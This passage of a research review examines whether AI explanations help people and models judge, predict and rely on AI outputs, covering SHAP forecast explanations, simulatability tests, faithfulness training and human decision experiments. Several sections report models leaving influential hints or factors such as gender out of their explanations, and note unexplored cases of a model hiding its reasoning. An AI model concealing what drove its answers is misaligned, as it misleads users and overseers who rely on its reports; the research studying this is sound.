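For that test, the researchers altered the records of past electricity use and had the forecasting model make new predictions. In the cold season they set the previous week's use to about 20% below the lowest figure on record, and in the warm season to about 20% above the highest. Forecasts based on such figures are unreliable. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 then explained the new forecasts from their SHAP scores, largely as if nothing were wrong. Language models that read these explanations recognised only half as many of the unreliable forecasts.

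Most of the drop came from DeepSeek-R1, whose detection rate fell from 55% to 29%. GPT-4o's rate could not fall much, because it caught only three of 60 unreliable forecasts without an explanation. With one, it caught one of 120. The explanations seem to have made the models more likely to call any forecast reliable, which would also explain the slight improvement on normal inputs. A simple program that compared the previous week's use with the historical range would have caught every altered case. The researchers recommend showing this kind of warning separately from the explanation, and preferably before it.

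The other tasks are less informative. The error was medium-sized in 29 of the 60 weeks, so a user who always answered "medium" would have been right 48% of the time. The language models scored lower than that in every version of the first two tasks. They may have had no good way of judging the error, in which case no explanation of the forecast could have helped much.

The small fall in accuracy in the first task, from 41.7% without the explanation to 39.2% with it, is probably an artefact of counting replies in the wrong format as incorrect. There were 13 such replies out of 120 without the explanation and 38 out of 240 with it. Excluding them gives 46.7% and 46.5%. The second experiment repeated the first task with the same explanations and information, and accuracy was 47.9% instead of 39.2%. This difference between two runs of the same condition is larger than most of the effects the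 researchers were looking for.

### Did the explanations raise confidence?

According to the paper's abstract, the explanations inflated the models' confidence because text was present, not because of what it contained. The evidence for this is weaker than the abstract suggests.

In the first task, average confidence was 3.33 when the models had only the forecast and its inputs, 3.81 when they also had SHAP scores and statistics on the forecaster's past accuracy, and 3.92 when the explanation was added. The last increase was not significant (p = 0.62).

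The placebo experiment gives the claim more support. Average confidence was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with a real one and 3.90 with a placebo. The real explanations raised confidence significantly, while the increase with placebos fell just short of significance (p = 0.0506). Real explanations and placebos did not differ significantly, but this doesn't show that they had the same effect.

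The placebos also contained real information, because each was a real explanation of the forecast for a different week. In the example that Lukassen and colleagues print, several points cover the forecaster's usual error, overall accuracy and starting baseline, which are the same for every week. A user could reasonably become more confident after reading these points, even though the explanation was for the wrong forecast. A statement such as "this move is the most advantageous" is a much better placebo because it gives the user no such information.

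Confidence did not rise in the third or fourth task. In the third task, the models given explanations were right in 24% of the cases where their confidence was 3 and 71% of those where it was 5, compared with 41% and 56% without explanations. The explanations may have made the models' confidence a better indicator of when they were likely to be wrong, although a direct test of this difference was not significant (p = 0.095).

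### What the null results leave open

The first four experiments found no significant gain in accuracy, but the explanations may still have had an effect. To claim that an effect was practically zero, Lukassen and colleagues required a 95% probability that it was smaller than about five percentage points. For the explanations, that probability ranged from 12.8% to 44.7%. In the fourth task, the data were compatible with anything from a drop of a quarter in the odds of a right answer to a more than fourfold rise.

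The explanations also had little to add, because they mostly restated in words the SHAP scores and statistics that the users already had. A language model can read a list of numbers without help, but a person who has never heard of SHAP might gain much more from plain sentences. Lukassen and colleagues instead expect people to be more easily swayed than language models by fluent writing. Testing either possibility would require an experiment with people. The same two language models wrote and used the explanations, and both are old by 2026 standards.

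The researchers also did not rate the explanations in this study. They relied on their earlier work, in which explanations produced the same way had received high scores. They therefore had no poorly rated explanations for comparison and could not check whether better-rated ones were more useful. They can say only that a high average score did not guarantee a measurable benefit and did not prevent harm when the inputs were abnormal.

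### How far ratings and usefulness diverge

The studies found several kinds of mismatch between ratings and usefulness, and their consequences differ. In the food experiment, people preferred the explanation that was less helpful for catching mistakes, so a designer who followed their ratings would have made the wrong choice. In the placebo experiments, satisfaction ratings would not have helped a designer choose, because people were about equally satisfied with explanations whether or not they learned anything from them. On CommonsenseQA, raters saw a large difference in validity that did not matter for the classifier, so following the ratings would have done no harm.

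Evidence that ratings can favor the less helpful explanation comes mainly from one experiment, in which each person saw a handful of wrong recommendations. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence that ratings can miss a difference in helpfulness.

Ratings in the food experiment were more accurate when the comparison was between an explanation and none. They may also improve when people have tried the task, know how well they did and answer a question about what they learned. Other placebo studies have mixed results. In one cited by Shymanski and colleagues, placebos raised trust in a nutrition app as much as real explanations did. In another they cite, users' confidence differed between meaningful and meaningless heat maps.

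Of these studies, only Joshi and colleagues' analysis compares people's judgements of individual explanations with how much those explanations helped human readers, and it found a weak relationship. The others compare averages for two or three kinds of explanation, which is too few to estimate a correlation. None of the studies tested people with explanations from a current language model. On the evidence so far, a good rating is a weak reason to expect that an explanation will help, and developers choosing between two explanation methods would learn more from a small test on the task itself than from ratings.

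## Tests of whether explanations help predict a model's behaviour

Someone who knows how a model reaches its answers should be able to predict what it will answer next. Simulatability tests therefore measure how much an explanation helps someone predict a model's answers, whether or not those answers are correct.

### Forward and counterfactual tests

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that bacon is pork and that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, don't commonly eat pork.

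In a forward test, a person has to predict GPT-4's answer to this question without having seen it:

1. The person studies some other questions together with GPT-4's answers.
2. They read the BLT question and guess how GPT-4 will answer.
3. They study the other questions again, this time with GPT-4's explanations.
4. They guess again. Any gain in accuracy over many such questions comes from the explanations.

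In a counterfactual test, the person knows the answer to the BLT question and has to predict the answer to an altered version:

1. The person reads the BLT question and GPT-4's answer, "yes".
2. They guess how GPT-4 will answer an altered question, such as whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca.
3. They read GPT-4's explanation of its first answer and guess again.
4. The researcher puts the altered question to GPT-4 and checks both guesses.

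The explanation was coherent and factually sound, but it would lead anyone who read it to expect another yes, and GPT-4 answered no.

### Explanations that give the answer away

Some early studies had people predict the answer to the same question that the explanation was about. This makes the task trivial, because the explanation can reveal the answer. For example, GPT-4's explanation concluded that a BLT might be hard to find. A reader could predict "yes" from that sentence without learning anything about how GPT-4 decides, just as they could from "the answer is yes".

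Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, corrected for this statistically. They trained a language model, T5, to predict another model's answers from the question, the explanation or both. If T5 could predict the answer from the explanation alone, they counted the explanation as leaking. They then calculated how much explanations raised T5's accuracy over the question alone, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and gave the two groups equal weight:

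adjusted score = ½ × (gain with leaking explanations + gain with non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 90 out of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy from 60% to 95%, while the other 10 make no difference. The unadjusted gain is 31.5 points, but the adjusted score is 17.5.

The correction is partial, because the gain within the leaking group may still come from explanations giving away the answer. Weighting the two groups equally also makes the score unstable when nearly all explanations leak. In e-SNLI, for example, only about 3% of the human explanations don't leak, but they determine half of the score.

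Testing people on a different question from the one explained largely avoids the problem. But if the model is usually right, people can still predict its answers well by working out the correct ones themselves.

### Five kinds of explanation for a classifier

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested people on inputs other than the ones explained, so that the explanations could not reveal the answers. The classifier was wrong on half of the test inputs, so people could not score well just by giving the correct label. In the counterfactual test, altering the input changed the classifier's prediction half of the time.

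The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They predicted how one classifier would label film reviews as positive or negative, or how another would judge from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each test used one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME listed the features that mattered most, with a weight for each.
- Anchor gave a rule that was usually enough for the prediction, such as the presence of the word "bittersweet".
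- Prototype showed a similar example that the classifier had learned from.
- Decision boundary changed the input step by step until the prediction flipped.
- Composite combined the other four.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw the explanations. It groups the same responses first by type of data and then by type of test. The ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7.

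| | Film reviews | Income records | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests | Rating: reviews | Rating: income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% | – | – |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 | 4.78 | 5.36 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 | 3.86 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 | 4.45 | 4.20 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 | 3.85 | 4.61 |
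| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 | 4.47 | 5.10 |

Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant: LIME's on the income records and Prototype's in the counterfactual tests. If no explanation had any effect, chance would still produce one significant change on average. The margins of error were around ten points, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate benefits.

To predict a model's behaviour on a new input, a reader needs an explanation that still applies to that input. In one failure, a classifier had labelled a review positive that called a film "bittersweet", and Anchor gave that word as its rule. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed some other words, so the rule no longer applied and gave no hint of what the classifier would do. The classifier labelled the altered review negative, and only 7 of 13 responses given after the explanations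 predicted this.

Participants rated whether an explanation showed why the system behaved as it did, which is closer to measuring perceived insight into the model than how convincing an explanation sounds. LIME had the highest ratings for both types of data and was also the most helpful on the income records. Composite explanations had the second-highest ratings for both types, but raised accuracy on the income records by only 0.3 points.

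Hase and Bansal also checked whether students predicted better after reading explanations they had rated more highly. For the film reviews, they estimated that a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The range for the income records was almost the same. They found no evidence that ratings predict usefulness, but they acknowledge that this does not rule out a relationship. The results are compatible with a rise of about five points for one step on the scale, which would be substantial.

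### Precision and generality of free-text explanations

Chen and colleagues applied the counterfactual test to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For each explanation, they had language models write altered questions that the explanation might help answer. Three crowdworkers then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one. For example, the explanation "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that the model will say pigs can use chopsticks, because pigs are omnivores. If the explanation were "omnivores can eat meat", the researchers would leave out the question about pigs and chopsticks, because the explanation implies no answer to it.

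They gave each explanation two scores:

precision = share of the remaining questions on which the model's answer matched the implied one

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of the remaining questions

If an explanation implies answers to six questions and the model gives five of those answers, precision is 5/6, or 83%. Generality is higher when the questions differ more. Chen and colleagues measured similarity in three ways, one of which is the share of words two questions have in common, ignoring words such as "is" and "to". "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?" share three of six different words, so generality would be 0.5 if these were the only two questions.

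The models answered yes/no questions from StrategyQA and, in a second task, judged which of two replies to an online post people had preferred. They wrote their explanations either before the answer, as a chain of thought, or after it. In the second task, GPT-4 replaced the crowdworkers in predicting the models' answers, because it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other.

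| Precision | GPT-3.5, before the answer | GPT-3.5, after the answer | GPT-4, before the answer | GPT-4, after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Preferred replies | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

GPT-4's explanations were more precise than GPT-3.5's on both tasks. Chen and colleagues had expected a chain of thought to be more precise because the answer follows from it, but found no clear difference.

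They also took questions the models had answered correctly and made the models justify the answer they had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. By contrast, Wiegreffe and colleagues' raters had accepted explanations just as readily when GPT-3 would not have given the answer being explained. The comparison isn't exact, since the explanations in Wiegreffe and colleagues' study supported correct answers and these supported wrong ones, but a prediction test can evidently detect some explanations for answers the model would not have chosen.

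To compare precision with plausibility, Chen and colleagues had people rate the four explanations of each question for factual correctness and coherence. The ratings' average correlation with precision was 0.012, or 0.021 by rank. They argue that noise can't explain this, because the raters' scores correlated with each other at about 0.38. But that figure reflects only noise in the ratings. The precision scores are noisy too, since each depends on a handful of altered questions, and this also pulls the correlation towards zero. The study could therefore have missed a weak relationship, though probably not a strong one. It is fairly good evidence that the more plausible of two explanations by these models was not much more likely to be the more precise one.

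Both models are long out of date. A precision of 80% also doesn't show what the explanation added, since a reader might have predicted 80% of the answers without it.

### How much self-explanations add

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) included the missing comparison in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most of the cases were short descriptions of people, from which the model had to say, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave. Each pair contained an original case and an altered one from the same dataset that differed in one or two features, such as age and blood pressure.

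Mayne and colleagues' choice of cases avoids a problem in the earlier test, because their descriptions contain the facts needed to predict the model's answer. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, and the altered question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A reader may follow the reasoning and still not know what weight the model would assign to a dollar bill.

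Five other language models predicted the answers, first without the explanation and then with it. No people took part. The explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy for every one of the 18 models, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Because a predictor that is already accurate has less room to improve, the researchers also calculated a normalised gain:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

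If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they close 6 points of the 20-point gap to 100%, so the normalised gain is 30%. A 6-point rise from 60% would be a normalised gain of 15%. Across the models, the explanations closed between 11.0% and 36.5% of the gap.

Some of the gap can't be closed, because a model may give different answers to the same question. The researchers estimated that even a predictor that knew each model's most likely answer would reach only 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B. The measured gains were 35.6% and 34.9%, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

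Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. If self-explanations draw on knowledge that only the model has, they should help more than these substitutes. They helped more in every model family, but only slightly. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. For Gemma 3, the figures were 35.0% and 33.2%.

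The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. By the same figures, however, a model with no access to the one being explained could provide about nine-tenths of the benefit. This may be because current models weigh factors such as chest pain or salary in similar ways, so a good explanation of one model also describes another fairly well. A large normalised gain therefore shows that an explanation is informative, but not that the model got the information by observing its own reasoning.

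In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. One such case was a moral dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle is reasonable and easy to follow, but the model's choice depended on gender, which its explanation didn't mention. Normalised gains were lowest on moral dilemmas of this kind (6.0%) and highest on diabetes cases (42.8%).

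The gain did not rise steadily with model size outside the smaller open models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer effect of size in ten older open models on a related task. The larger models were much better at writing a small edit that would change their own answer.

### When people make the predictions

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar comparison with both people and model judges. Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to altered StrategyQA questions, with and without its explanation of its answer to the original question. With the explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

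The abstract calls the improvement in accuracy consistent, which overstates the human results. Across seven ways of altering the questions, the change in accuracy ranged from a fall of two points to a rise of six, and in three of them it was one point or less. Readers' confidence rose far more than their accuracy, so they mostly became more confident without predicting any better.

Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also settled the altered question. In other cases, a persuasive detail misled people. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

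The model judges gained much more, about 15 points for the stronger judge and 30 for the weaker one. Part of this difference may come from the scoring. Without explanations, the weaker judge's accuracy was as low as 40.5% on one type of question, which is worse than guessing, presumably because it could decline to answer. People had to answer every question. Even so, the results give little reason to expect that people would gain as much from Mayne and colleagues' explanations as the five models did.

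### Causes that explanations leave out

An explanation can help a reader predict a model's answers and still omit something that influenced them. Suppose a model correctly says that it assesses heart patients by their chest pain and blood pressure, but doesn't mention that it also treats everyone over 60 as ill. A test that alters patients' details can reveal this omission only when it moves a patient across that age. If only one altered case in ten does so, a reader who relies on the explanation can be right nine times out of ten.

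Researchers can test for omissions directly by adding something to a question that may influence the model's answer, then checking whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added cues such as a suggested answer and found that models' chains of thought left out cues that had swayed them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues used this approach on reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before a separate visible answer, and found that these models also left out some of the cues that influenced them.

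*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its thinking but not in its visible answer. In another 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither. The visible answer therefore left out the hint's influence in about two-thirds of cases.

These figures don't contradict Mayne and colleagues' positive result, because the altered cases in that study contained no planted hints. They varied ordinary features such as occupation and tumour size, which models can usually discuss easily. Mayne and colleagues also object that hint tests become less informative as models improve and are no longer misled by hints. That is a good reason not to rely on hint tests alone, but a prediction test with ordinary cases can't replace them.

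In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) tested a different kind of self-explanation, models' reports of their own state. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. With each action, they rated their strain from 1 to 7. They could use a tool described as clearing "processing strain", though it had no effect on the task.

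After using this tool, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect or none. Two of the four models still lowered their ratings when instructed to ignore such language and report only on progress. None of the 200 runs succeeded, so the lower ratings were not a sign of progress.

Changing the wording of the tool changed the reports, even though the task stayed the same. Szeider recognises that the wording may also have changed something inside the models, which the reports then described accurately. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using such reports to track a task, but only indirect evidence about the reasons models give for their answers.

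### Training models to name the causes

In July 2026, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, reported an attempt to reduce omissions by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the outputs researchers want. The training repeats four steps:

1. The model answers a question, such as why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. It chooses "to be helpful".
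2. The researchers insert a word, so that Jordan now "secretly" stayed late, and the model answers and explains again.
3. They check whether the answer changed, perhaps to "to take credit", and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word.
4. The model earns a reward if it mentioned a word that changed its answer, or left out one that didn't.

Without the second half of the reward, a model could do well by mentioning every insertion. The researchers evaluated the result by calculating the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. If half of the insertions change the answer, and a model mentions 83% of those and 17% of the others, the correlation is 0.66.

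Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, scored close to zero before training. Training raised scores to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on datasets the models had not trained on. The researchers looked for signs of cheating, such as copying large parts of the question into the explanation, and report finding none.

In a simpler method, the researchers trained the models on labelled examples to predict whether an insertion would change their answer. The models learned to do this well, but they still didn't mention these influences when asked to explain an answer. Predicting an influence and including it in an explanation therefore seem to be separate skills.

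The improvement was mostly limited to the kind of insertion used in training. Llama trained on random words became slightly better at disclosing a user's suggested opinion, but Qwen did not, and training on opinions didn't improve disclosure of random words. This is a limitation because nobody can train a model on every influence it might later fail to disclose.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports better transfer for a narrower skill. Models trained to predict how various edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour also did substantially better on planted hints. However, a model that can predict the effect of a specified edit doesn't necessarily mention the cause of its behaviour in an ordinary explanation.

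Training a model to explain its behaviour can also change that behaviour. A model might learn to say that a hint sways it, but stop being swayed during the same training. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) compares trained models' explanations with their behaviour before and after training. According to its subtitle, the explanations change along with the behaviour, even though the training examples describe the original model.

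### Where prediction is the right test

Predicting a model's behaviour is close to what an auditor does. An auditor who wants to know whether a model treats men and women alike can read its stated principle, work out what it implies when the genders are swapped, and test the model on the swapped case. Developers deciding where to deploy a model also need to predict how it will behave on inputs they haven't tried. For both, correctly predicting that the model will make a mistake is as useful as correctly predicting that it will get something right.

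Average accuracy is not enough for an audit of rare but serious failures. An explanation can help predict a model's behaviour in 95 ordinary cases and conceal the cause of five serious failures. Mayne and colleagues say that their metric may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. They also tested models with no obvious reason to mislead, and leave open whether the results would hold for a model that tried to hide its reasoning.

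Testing whether people can predict a system's output is a poor substitute for measuring the decisions they make with its help. A doctor who can predict that the system will diagnose pneumonia still doesn't know whether the patient has it. The prediction helps only if the doctor also has a reason to trust or doubt the diagnosis, such as recognising that the system is relying on the fact that the X-ray came from a portable machine. People may prefer different explanations for predicting outputs and for making decisions, as they did in Buçinca and colleagues' food experiments.

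## Experiments on decisions made with AI explanations

Researchers usually test whether explanations help people make better decisions by comparing how well people decide alone, with the AI's advice, and with both the advice and an explanation.

Comparing the first two conditions shows the effect of the advice, and comparing the last two shows what the explanation adds. A study that leaves out the middle condition can't separate these effects, so researchers may attribute an improvement to the explanation when it came from the advice.

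The AI's own accuracy matters too. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues list eight earlier studies in which people did better with an AI that gave explanations than on their own. In all eight, the AI would have done even better alone. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people were 51.1% accurate on their own and 74.6% accurate with the AI's help, while the AI alone was 87.0% accurate.

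Researchers also split the results by whether the AI was right, because an average can hide two opposite effects. Suppose an AI labels 50 reviews and gets 42 right. If an explanation leads people to accept one more of the right labels and one more of the eight wrong ones, their overall accuracy hardly changes, but they miss a mistake they would have caught without it.

### Reviews and logic questions

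Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, to give explanations a fair chance of producing complementary performance. In all, 1,626 crowdworkers either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools.

| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
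| Number of questions | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Accuracy of people alone in pilot tests | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| Accuracy of the AI | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Form of explanation | Highlights | Highlights | One or two sentences |

Participants earned money for each right answer. For the reviews they also earned a bonus if they got more than 90% right, which they couldn't do by copying an AI that was right 84% of the time. After each review they learned whether they had been right, so they could work out how far to trust the AI. People who use AI at work often don't get feedback this quickly.

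The advice always came with the AI's confidence, such as 62.7%, so an explanation had to provide something beyond that number. One version explained only the AI's answer. Another also covered the second most likely answer, for instance by highlighting the most negative part of a review that the AI had labelled positive. A third, called adaptive, included the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low.

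People who saw the AI's advice and confidence but no explanation judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 82% for people working alone and 84% for the AI. When the AI's answer was also explained, accuracy was 88%, which was not significantly different. In the other tasks, people with advice were also more accurate than either people alone or the AI, but no form of explanation improved accuracy significantly over showing the confidence score.

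Explanations may have had little to add to the confidence score. On the beer reviews, the AI was right in 24 of the 25 cases where it was most confident and in 18 of the other 25. Someone who followed the AI in the first group and used their own judgment in the second would get about 89% of the reviews right, if they were as accurate on those 25 as they were overall. That is what people actually scored. To do much better, they would have needed help with the 25 reviews where the AI was less confident.

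Bansal and colleagues found that explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right but, on beer reviews and LSAT questions, less accurate when it was wrong. Explaining two answers seemed to reduce this harm, but it also reduced the benefit when the AI was right. The adaptive version made people less likely to agree with the AI when its confidence was low, as intended. But people who doubt an answer don't necessarily find the right one, and overall accuracy did not improve.

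Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, explaining its answer raised accuracy by about 5% compared with showing only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily recognise these mistakes and trusted the AI less readily after seeing a few. In written comments, 30% of participants who judged book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those who answered LSAT questions.

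In their comments, about 42% of the people who had explanations mentioned using them, some to read the review faster. Only about 5% described using them to check the AI's reasoning, and people who use an explanation as a summary won't catch many mistakes with it.

The AI was a RoBERTa model, which is long out of date. The researchers wrote the LSAT explanations themselves, drawing on a preparation book, because no program could then produce reasonable ones. The result is also limited because people saw the advice before forming their own view, which may have anchored their judgment, and because the researchers had removed ambiguous reviews so that every question had a clear answer.

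### Professional fraud analysts

Crowdworkers don't need much expertise to judge beer reviews. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus et al., 2021) instead tested three professional fraud analysts on the fraud-detection system they used at work. The analysts reviewed transactions with only the transaction data, with the data and the model's fraud score, or with the data, the score and an explanation. The explanations came from TreeInterpreter, LIME or a version of SHAP, which all show how features of the transaction affected the score.

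The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, when they saw only the data. Adding the model's score lowered their accuracy, and all three kinds of explanation recovered only part of that loss. If Jesus and colleagues had compared the explanations only with the score alone, they would have found that explanations helped, but missed that the analysts made better decisions with neither.

A company with thousands of transactions to review might accept a small loss of accuracy in exchange for speed. But the accuracy figures come from an artificial mix of cases, half of them fraudulent. Honest transactions normally far outnumber fraudulent ones, so an analyst's habit of blocking too many transactions would matter more in practice than in the experiment.

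*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) describes a second experiment in the same setting. Three professional analysts again took part, but the researchers made the set-up more like the analysts' normal work. They also added explanations from an improvised method, which served much like placebos. This time they found no evidence that explanations improved on the model's score.

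The two experiments disagree, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either. Testing a system with the people who actually use it makes the task realistic, but three analysts can't represent a profession, however many transactions they review. This is because an explanation might suit one analyst's habits and distract another.

### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

People may ignore explanations because checking them takes too much effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). Participants saw an AI's answer about which exit a maze led to, sometimes with the route marked as an explanation.

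A route marked on a maze is easy to check, since a mistake shows up where the line crosses a wall. Checking the route saves a lot of effort on a hard maze but little on a simple one, which is about as quick to solve. Explanations reduced overreliance on the AI for hard mazes but not for easier ones. When the researchers made the explanations harder to follow, people relied too much on the AI again. Offering more money for correct answers reduced overreliance, presumably because it made checking more worthwhile.

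In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, an article from Stanford's AI research institute HAI, Vasconcelos uses the same idea to account for an earlier failure. An AI had summarised a passage for people and explained its summary. Checking the explanation took as much work as reading the passage, so people unsurprisingly accepted the AI's answer without doing either.

*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues more broadly that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Even an explanation that is easy to understand or accurately describes the AI's reasoning may not do this.

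If an AI says that 8,051 is not a prime number, most people would need a while to check. If it explains that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can confirm the answer with one multiplication. The explanation establishes the answer whether the AI found these factors by calculation, by memory or by luck.

With the pneumonia explanation, by contrast, the doctor could confirm that the shadow on the lung was there, but not that pneumonia had caused it. Fok and Weld think most tasks, like this one, don't allow easy verification, whatever form an explanation takes. If they are right, better explanation methods won't help much with many of the decisions for which people most want explanations.

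Their account fits much of the evidence. Highlighted words in a review don't show whether the whole review is positive, and the highlights gave no measurable advantage over a confidence score. The pictures of similar plates in Buçinca and colleagues' study made some of the AI's mistakes visible, and people caught more mistakes with the pictures than with ingredient lists.

Taken literally, though, the claim is too strong, because an explanation that only persuades can still make people more accurate when the AI is much better than they are at the task. The claim is more convincing for complementary performance, where people have to notice which of the AI's answers are wrong.

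Fok and Weld also distinguish two ways of judging whether someone relied on an AI appropriately: by whether the AI turned out to be right (outcome-graded reliance), or by whether following it was sensible given what the person could know (strategy-graded reliance). Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time on a type of scan and an AI 95%, and nothing about a particular scan suggests a mistake. Following the AI is the better strategy, even if the AI turns out to be wrong this time. In most experiments, that decision would count as overreliance because reliance is graded by outcome. Some of the overreliance they report may therefore be reasonable behaviour by people who could not have spotted the error.

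### Explanations from language models

A language model can write an explanation for almost any question, but the explanation may contain false statements, and readers often can't verify them from the text alone. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to decide whether factual claims were true. Some read a language model's verdict and explanation, while others read passages retrieved by a search system.

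People who read the explanations worked faster than those who read the passages, with similar overall accuracy. But when an explanation was wrong, they relied on it too much. Having the model argue both that a claim was true and that it was false reduced this overreliance but gave no significant advantage over the passages. Showing people an explanation along with the passages was no better than showing the passages alone.

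Si and colleagues concluded that explanations may not be a reliable substitute for reading the evidence when mistakes have serious consequences. Language models have improved greatly since 2023, and a current one would get more of the claims right. People would then have fewer errors to catch, but people who rarely see errors may also check less often.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), reasoning traces and explanations written after the answer made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct. But arguments both for and against the answer helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

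In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues looked for features of a response that could help people notice mistakes. They first asked people to think aloud while using a language model to answer questions. Three features affected how much people relied on the responses: explanations, inconsistencies within the explanations, and links to sources. The researchers then varied these features in a controlled experiment.

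Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. Fok and Weld's account would predict this, because a source lets people check the answer against something outside the model. But a source can only settle whether an answer is right if it is relevant and people read it.

Inconsistencies also reduced overreliance. For example, a model might say that one river is 300 kilometres long and another 250, and then conclude that the second is longer. A reader who notices the contradiction has good reason to doubt the answer. Training the model to write more plausible explanations would probably remove such contradictions. If the wrong answers remained, users would lose a useful warning.

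### A case where explanations helped a great deal

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also uses LSAT questions, this time with explanations written by a language model. The AI's answers were right 60% of the time. People saw its answer alone, with probabilities, with an expert's explanation, or with the language model's explanation.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Accuracy |
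|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% |
| Predicted probabilities | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 55.5% |
| A language model's explanation | 72.5% |

People who read the language model's explanations agreed with 89.2% of the AI's right answers and found the right answer in 47.5% of the cases where the AI was wrong, the highest rates of the four groups. So these explanations did more than persuade people to agree, although people left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

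The group shown the explanations scored 24 points higher than the group shown only the AI's answers, partly because the answer-only group did so badly. That group would have scored 60% by accepting every answer, but it rejected too many correct ones and fell 11.5 points short. The group shown the explanations beat 60% by 12.5 points and was the only group to do better than the AI.

These results differ sharply from Bansal and colleagues' results on LSAT questions, and the reason isn't clear. An LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, so readers can check each step of an explanation against the text, but this was true in both experiments. Bansal and colleagues limited their explanations to two sentences, which may have left readers with little to check. They also gave every group the AI's confidence, although probabilities did not help people in the later experiment.

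The sample was also small. If each person contributed one accuracy score, the reported test statistic and effect size imply about 80 to 90 people across the four groups. A difference this large between groups would be unlikely by chance (p < 0.001), but its exact size is uncertain. The experiment is still the best evidence among those in this section that a language model's explanations can help people both use good advice and correct bad advice.

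### Screening proposals for new health projects

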